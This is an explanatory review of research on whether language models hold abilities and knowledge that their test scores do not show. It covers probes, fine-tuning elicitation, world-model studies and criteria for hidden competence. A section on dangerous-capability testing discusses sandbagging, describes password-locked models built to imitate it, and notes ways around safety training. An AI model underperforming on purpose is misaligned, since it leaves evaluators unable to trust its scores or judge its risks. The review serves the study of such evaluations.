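It's uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Colour and size are independent, and an experimenter can turn up "blue" in an obvious way. A relation such as who loves whom can't be turned up in the same way, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often relational. The timing may differ too. In their experiments, the hidden ability appeared at almost the same step in every run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied saved versions of Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, taken from ten training runs per size, each with different starting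 weights. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed, but the starting weights affected when this happened.

### Facts that models recognise but do not state

Much of the research on hidden abilities in language models is about factual knowledge. Recalling a fact isn't composition, but a model can fail a two-hop question because it can't recall one of the facts in that setting.

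In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct from its internal states at the words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those to which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one.

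These groups make the effect look larger than it is overall, because the researchers defined them by how rarely the model was right. The probes also seldom did better than a measure based on the model's own output probabilities when tested on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on, so they did not detect a general internal record of what is true.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge more exactly. It measures a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. External knowledge is measured with scores based on the model's output probabilities, while scores for internal knowledge can also use its internal states. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal knowledge clearly exceeds its external knowledge, whichever output-based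 score is used to measure the latter.

For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When they ranked answers by the model's probability of producing them, the correct answer came first in three pairs. It came first in five when they used the probability that the model would call each answer true, and in all eight when they used a probe.

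Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the researchers had added the right answer whenever it was missing. That higher figure measures recognition, because it depends on the researchers supplying the missing answers. A student may recognize a name in a list without being able to recall it, and a test of recall should count that as a failure.

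### How much knowledge is really hidden?

Later studies compared probes with tougher baselines. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, using either that model's internal states or another model's. On questions where the models disagreed, probes using the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be information about the question that any capable model would have. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned. If it learned a misleading association, its states look much like those for a true fact.

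Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced one failure to a point close to the model's output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored exactly 50%. They then compared randomly chosen valid and invalid conclusions, where guessing would rank the valid one higher half the time. A probe ranked it higher 96% of the time, and the model's own preference for "yes" over "no" did so 89% of the time.

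The model's output therefore already separated most valid conclusions from invalid ones, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Suppose the preference for "yes" is usually about 5 for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones. A model that answers "yes" to anything above 0 will accept them all, while a cut-off of 4 would separate most of them. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing it at the median score worked just as well. This required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid, so the correction didn't teach the model any logic. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mainly by shifting the scores.

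Several models seem to have given a constant answer on PLANE, the adjective test, possibly for the same reason. Someone could check this by measuring how strongly each model favors one answer over the other before training any probe.

However, a misplaced cut-off doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their external scores also rank answers without using a cut-off. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is more relevant. When models wrote out conclusions in their own words, ten visible features of the answer, including its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Studies of hidden knowledge should include a baseline that uses such features.

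Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a model's outputs instead of probes to test whether it has encoded a fact. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it in at least one of two tasks that reproduce the passage leading up to it on Wikipedia. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly. Two ask about the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at that club.

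One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of them but couldn't directly recall 26–34%. When the models could reason before answering, they still couldn't recall 11–12%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. Real results aren't independent, but passing at least one of two tasks is always an easier standard than passing all four.

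Other results are better evidence that the models had stored facts they couldn't recall. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, but no harder in multiple-choice form. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5–20% of those that weren't encoded. If reasoning had only helped the models guess or work out the answers, those two rates should have been closer.

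Another way to test recall is to give the model a cue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the answer and has the model produce the rest. Any cue narrows the possible answers, so the study compares the correct first token with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often on examples of one task. It can bring out an ability that prompts do not, or teach a new one, and the score afterwards may be the same in either case.

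In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models that they knew had a hidden ability. They trained the models to solve problems well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

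One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the demonstration must have revealed an ability the model already had. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other kinds, including some behind a different password. An artificial lock may be easier to remove than a natural obstacle, though the results were broadly similar for networks that learned the lock while training from scratch.

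The amount of data needed is therefore a useful clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn it into a measure. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. An answer with a probability of 50% costs one bit, and one with a probability of 100% costs nothing. With n examples,

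excess description length = sum of the recorded losses − n × average loss on new examples after training.

This estimates how much useful information the model absorbed. In the invented cases below, a model starts out guessing on a task with 100 yes-or-no examples.

| What happens during fine-tuning | Sum of losses | Final loss on 100 new examples | Information absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is certain and correct after four examples | 4 bits | 0 | 4 bits |
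| Its loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 | About 50 bits | 0 | About 50 bits |
| The labels are random, so it never improves | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 |

The first two models start and finish with the same scores, but the first absorbs far less, which suggests that it already had most of the ability. The measure subtracts the final loss because a model can see a lot of data without learning anything that applies to new cases, as the example with random labels shows.

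A model that performs well after only a few training examples may still have learned the ability from them. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can settle a great deal of uncertainty about which rule applies, so a model may learn very quickly if it has only a few possibilities to choose between. Early examples may also just teach the answer format, which improves the score without adding to the ability.

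Another approach is to measure the size of the change to the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) found that programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well at translation and mathematics. A few kilobytes can't hold a bilingual dictionary, so the models must have learned most of what they needed for translation during pretraining.

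A separate control is to train a network with random weights on the same examples. If it learns the task just as well, the examples were enough to teach it, and the pretrained model's success is little evidence of what it could do before seeing them. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) shows why this comparison works best with little data. On its smallest data set, of 100,000 tokens, networks trained from scratch needed two to five times as many passes over the data as pretrained ones, but on large data sets both needed about the same number.

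If only the pretrained model succeeds, pretraining contributed something, but perhaps only knowledge of English or a general readiness to learn. A stricter control for compositional abilities would be a second model pretrained on similar text without the relevant combinations. Researchers could fine-tune both models on a few of these combinations and test them on others. If the original model did better, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned to compose such combinations before fine-tuning.

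Researchers can also compare the model's internals before and after fine-tuning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. If this holds for the task being tested, researchers should be able to find a weaker version of the circuit before fine-tuning.

### Low scores in tests of dangerous abilities

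Uncertainty about low scores matters when developers test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. A sound test can show that a model is able to do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do so under the conditions tried, and someone may find a better prompt after the model's release. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that people regularly discover new ways around models' safety training, so current methods give only a lower bound on what someone could get a model to do.

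Donoway and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, make a similar point about fine-tuning. A model can get the same score at first whether an ability is latent or absent. But bringing out a latent ability may take so little data and computing power that people with few resources could do it. Teaching the model an ability from scratch takes more of both, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

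Evaluators can raise the lower bound on a model's ability by fine-tuning it. If training on good demonstrations doesn't help, the ability is more likely to be missing. But in the password experiments, poor demonstrations recovered less of the ability, and people may be unable to write good ones for tasks the model can do better than they can. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of demonstrating them, can also fail if the model never produces a good answer to reward. Neither method measures what the model could do with better tools or much more training.

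A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The password-locked models are a simple imitation of this. Fine-tuning recovered their abilities, which suggests that it can also overcome sandbagging when good demonstrations are available.

For safety, it may not matter whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. If 100 examples are enough to make a model dangerous, anyone with the examples and the model's weights can make it dangerous either way. The difference matters much more for claims about what a model has already learned. If a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, the model may have a hidden ability, but the score is no evidence that it does. An evaluator can therefore reasonably prepare for an ability even when a researcher has no grounds to claim that the model has it.

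## What evidence would justify saying that a model knows more than its score shows?

A defender of a model can nearly always blame a low score on something other than a missing ability. If the model fails with one prompt, the defender can say the wording was confusing. If it fails with a clearer prompt, they can say it needed more room to work, and if it fails with more room, they can say memorised answers got in the way. Critics can object that no result would refute a claim defended like this, so we learn nothing about the model from it.

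### What could refute a claim of hidden competence?

The objection holds for claims that don't name a cause. But if a claim names a cause, researchers can test it by removing that cause and checking whether the score rises. Sometimes it doesn't. For example, Lawsen attributed failures at Tower of Hanoi partly to the length of the solutions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

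*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests in the same way whether missing knowledge causes errors. Its questions come in three levels, based on how much work it takes to apply the required knowledge. When the experimenters supplied that knowledge, seven of the eight models got at least 83.3% of the middle-level questions right, so most errors at that level had come from lacking the knowledge. At the hardest level, accuracy was still only 62.7% to 94.3% with the knowledge supplied, so missing knowledge couldn't explain all the errors there.

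Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turn competence into a quantity that can come out low. They begin with an account of which properties should determine the answer. To complete "orangutans are", for example, a model should use the fact that orangutans are a kind of primate, but it shouldn't matter whether the sentence is about one orangutan or several. They then change the model's representation of each property and compare its output with what the account predicts:

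competence = average of S(output after the change, predicted output),

where S measures how similar the two outputs are, from 0 to 1. A model that relies on irrelevant properties loses points even if its ordinary answers are right. The measure is only as good as the account of the task, and it is hard to change one property without damaging others. It would also miss a competence that some obstacle keeps from reaching the output, so it doesn't remove the need to name the obstacle.

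An ability that rarely shows is of little use to someone who only wants the task done, so the ordinary score is the right measure for them. But a developer can't tell from that score whether to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model.

A test score is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that someone can get perfect exam scores and still lack understanding, and argues that assessing understanding always partly involves assessing whether a competence will transfer to new tasks. The same should apply to claims of hidden competence. If saying that a model has an ability doesn't help predict what it will do on other tasks, critics are right to ignore the claim.

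### Which causes are auxiliary?

Millière and Rathkopf count a cause of failure as auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. They reason that when we explain how a system does a task, we pick out a few of the many things that affect its behaviour and assume that the rest stay stable or have little influence. Which causes count as auxiliary can therefore differ between systems.

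A clear example is Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition, in which memorised answers interfered with a separate, general method. To the extent that this method had already formed, the interference was an auxiliary factor that hid what the network had learned.

The dispute over letter-string analogies is much harder to settle. Webb and colleagues blamed counting for the models' failures with a rearranged alphabet. Suppose a model solves the ordinary problems by recalling memorised facts, such as that Q comes two letters after O. Counting plays no part in its successes, so its failure to count is auxiliary under the criterion. If another model counts in both alphabets but makes mistakes in the unfamiliar one, the failure lies in the parts that normally produce success, so under the criterion it is a failure of the ability.

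This is backwards, because the model that counts letters has the more general method. The criterion should therefore also require that the parts responsible for success amount to the ability in question and not to a shortcut. Even then, looking inside the model can't settle whether finding the letter two places on is part of the analogy or only a means of expressing the answer, so someone has to decide.

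### Good directions without a map

A claim of hidden competence usually rests on a test the model passes, so it matters what passing can show. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east", and the model learned to predict the next move. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes through slightly altered versions of the map, and one on random walks.

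The shortest-route model seemed to have learned the city's layout. For pairs of places that did not appear together in training, 99% of its routes were valid and 97% were the shortest possible.

Legal moves, however, are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. Every column stays legal until it is full, so choosing at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board. A better test is whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, as it should if it represents them as ending in the same place. On this test, where a perfect map would score 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50.

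They also replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same models' internal states. The last column shows the share of intersections they could identify from those states with at least 90% accuracy.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% | Intersections identified |
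|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest on altered maps | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers. To check whether a model with the right map could have produced such a map by making occasional errors, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map implied by those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that all three models were far from having recovered the street map.

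For the random-walk model, this conclusion was wrong. Beckmann and colleagues changed the model's internal state as if the taxi were at a different intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct move for the new position. It did so in only 8% of cases when they used vectors for random intersections, and never when they changed nothing. The model therefore had an accurate map and used it, but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position. Its vectors for about 4,500 intersections overlap, and the signal for the correct intersection weakened when the taxi had made many moves but was still far from its destination. This situation almost never occurred in training but accounted for more than half of the illegal moves. The errors that Vafa and colleagues had added were random, so they didn't reproduce this pattern.

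Anyone judging the two models by their directions alone would therefore overestimate the shortest-route model, which gave excellent directions but mostly lacked a map, and underestimate the random-walk model, which made errors but had one.

The random-walk model's failures may still not have been auxiliary. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, success on a difficult detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which shows that the map was usable. But the aid gave the model its position, which a driver has to work out. Losing track of position is therefore a failure of navigation, even though it is auxiliary to having a map.

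### Correct definitions and wrong applications

People usually take a correct definition as a sign that someone understands a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. They then tested the models on the concepts they had defined correctly. When asked to produce or edit an example, the models were wrong 40% of the time. When asked whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The paper reports this second failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

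In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions may not reveal their mistakes.

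A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions to pass exams. This is a fair criticism of the contrast Mancoridis and colleagues draw between models and people, which they support with examples of odd mistakes instead of people's scores. But it doesn't show that the models understand, because a student who can recite a definition but not use it doesn't understand the concept either.

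The result is a reason not to treat a model's best score as its true competence and explain away its lower scores. Someone who thinks GPT-4o understood rhyme schemes would have to identify what stopped it from finding a rhyme.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones seem to make fewer mistakes of this kind. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took calculations that models could already do and changed them so that the usual method no longer applied, for example by pushing an approximation outside its valid range. Failure rates on the changed versions ranged from 3% to 36% across nine model configurations, with weaker models failing more often. The experimenters had worked out in advance which wrong numbers the usual method would give, and several models returned exactly those numbers,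 which is much better evidence of a shortcut than a low score alone.

### One picture from two networks

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. One network drew a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train a second network of the same shape to draw that skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

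Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the bred network, but only in the final layer of the trained one. In the bred network, different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth, and changing a single weight could open or close the skull's mouth. Changing a single weight in the trained network only distorted the picture.

The two networks are equally competent at drawing this skull by the definition used so far, but the difference between them matters for later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares such pairs and finds that the orderly networks keep more of what they have learned when they train on something new.

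It is unclear how far this applies to language models, for which Kumar and colleagues' evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, a mistake GPT-4 no longer made. Gradient descent also doesn't always produce disorder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds compositional solutions when a network's depth and connections fall within a narrow range. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) had AI models, rather than people, choose the images. A resulting skull network had less disordered internal states than Kumar and colleagues' trained network, but its states didn't separate neatly into features such as eyes and mouths.

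### Five requirements

Millière and Buckner recommend settling disputes about competence with a combination of careful behavioural tests and causal interventions. The cases above suggest what that combination should include:

1. A named auxiliary cause. Without one, the claim makes no prediction that could fail.
2. A change that removes the cause without supplying the answer. Telling the taxi model where it was went some way towards supplying the answer.
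3. A control showing that the aid doesn't create the ability. A comparison model without the relevant training should improve less when it gets the same aid.
4. An intervention showing that the model uses the structure. A probe can't show this, even with a control task.
5. Success on new combinations. The shortest-route model would have passed any test made of ordinary trips.

The study of the random-walk taxi model comes close to meeting all five. Beckmann and colleagues named a cause, showed by intervention that the model used its map, and tested it on trips longer than those in its training. The study's weak point is the help the model received. A useful control would be to give the shortest-route model the same help. If that model improved as much, the improvement would be due to the help rather than the map.

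### An invented example

Suppose a language model reads 200 sentences of varying length, such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot was thanked by the nurse". It has to give the position of the word that names who did the thanking, which is 2 in the first sentence and 7 in the second. It gets 80 right, or 40%. Researchers suspect that it knows who thanked whom but can't count words. The table shows how they could test this, and what result at each stage would count against their suspicion.

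| Requirement | Test | Result | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named cause | Ask separately for the position of a given word, and compare sentences where the model counts correctly with the rest | 74 of 90 right where it counts correctly, 6 of 110 where it doesn't | Similar accuracy in both groups |
| Removal without the answer | Ask for the person instead of the position, after four worked examples | 180 of 200 right (90%) | About 50%, the score for guessing between two people |
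| Control for the aid | Give the same prompt to a similar model trained on text with the words of each sentence shuffled | 104 of 200 right (52%) | About 90% |
| Use of the structure | Swap the parts of the two people's internal states that mark who acted | The answer switches in 171 of the 180 correct cases, but in only 7 with random changes of the same size | Few switches, or as many with random changes |
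| New combinations | Introduce invented nouns only as the person thanked, then test them as the person thanking | 166 of 200 right (83%) | About 50% or lower |

Half the sentences are passive, so a model that always named the first person would also score 50% once it no longer had to give positions. The control needs a check too, because the shuffled-text model might be bad at using worked examples. We could rule this out if it scored 95% when given worked examples of a task that doesn't depend on word order, such as identifying which word names an animal.

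These results would justify saying that the model works out who did what to whom in simple sentences, and that having to count words hid this. They wouldn't show that it can manage deeply nested sentences, which the researchers didn't test. The 40% would still be the right figure for anyone who needs word positions.

Other results would support weaker claims. If the model scored only 52% with the invented nouns, the researchers could still say that counting had hidden an ability, but one limited to familiar words. If the shuffled-text model also scored 90%, the worked examples might have taught the task, and the original 40% could have accurately measured what the model knew beforehand. If swapping the internal states changed nothing, the researchers would still know from the 90% score that the model could answer such questions, but they wouldn't have found the structure it uses to do so.
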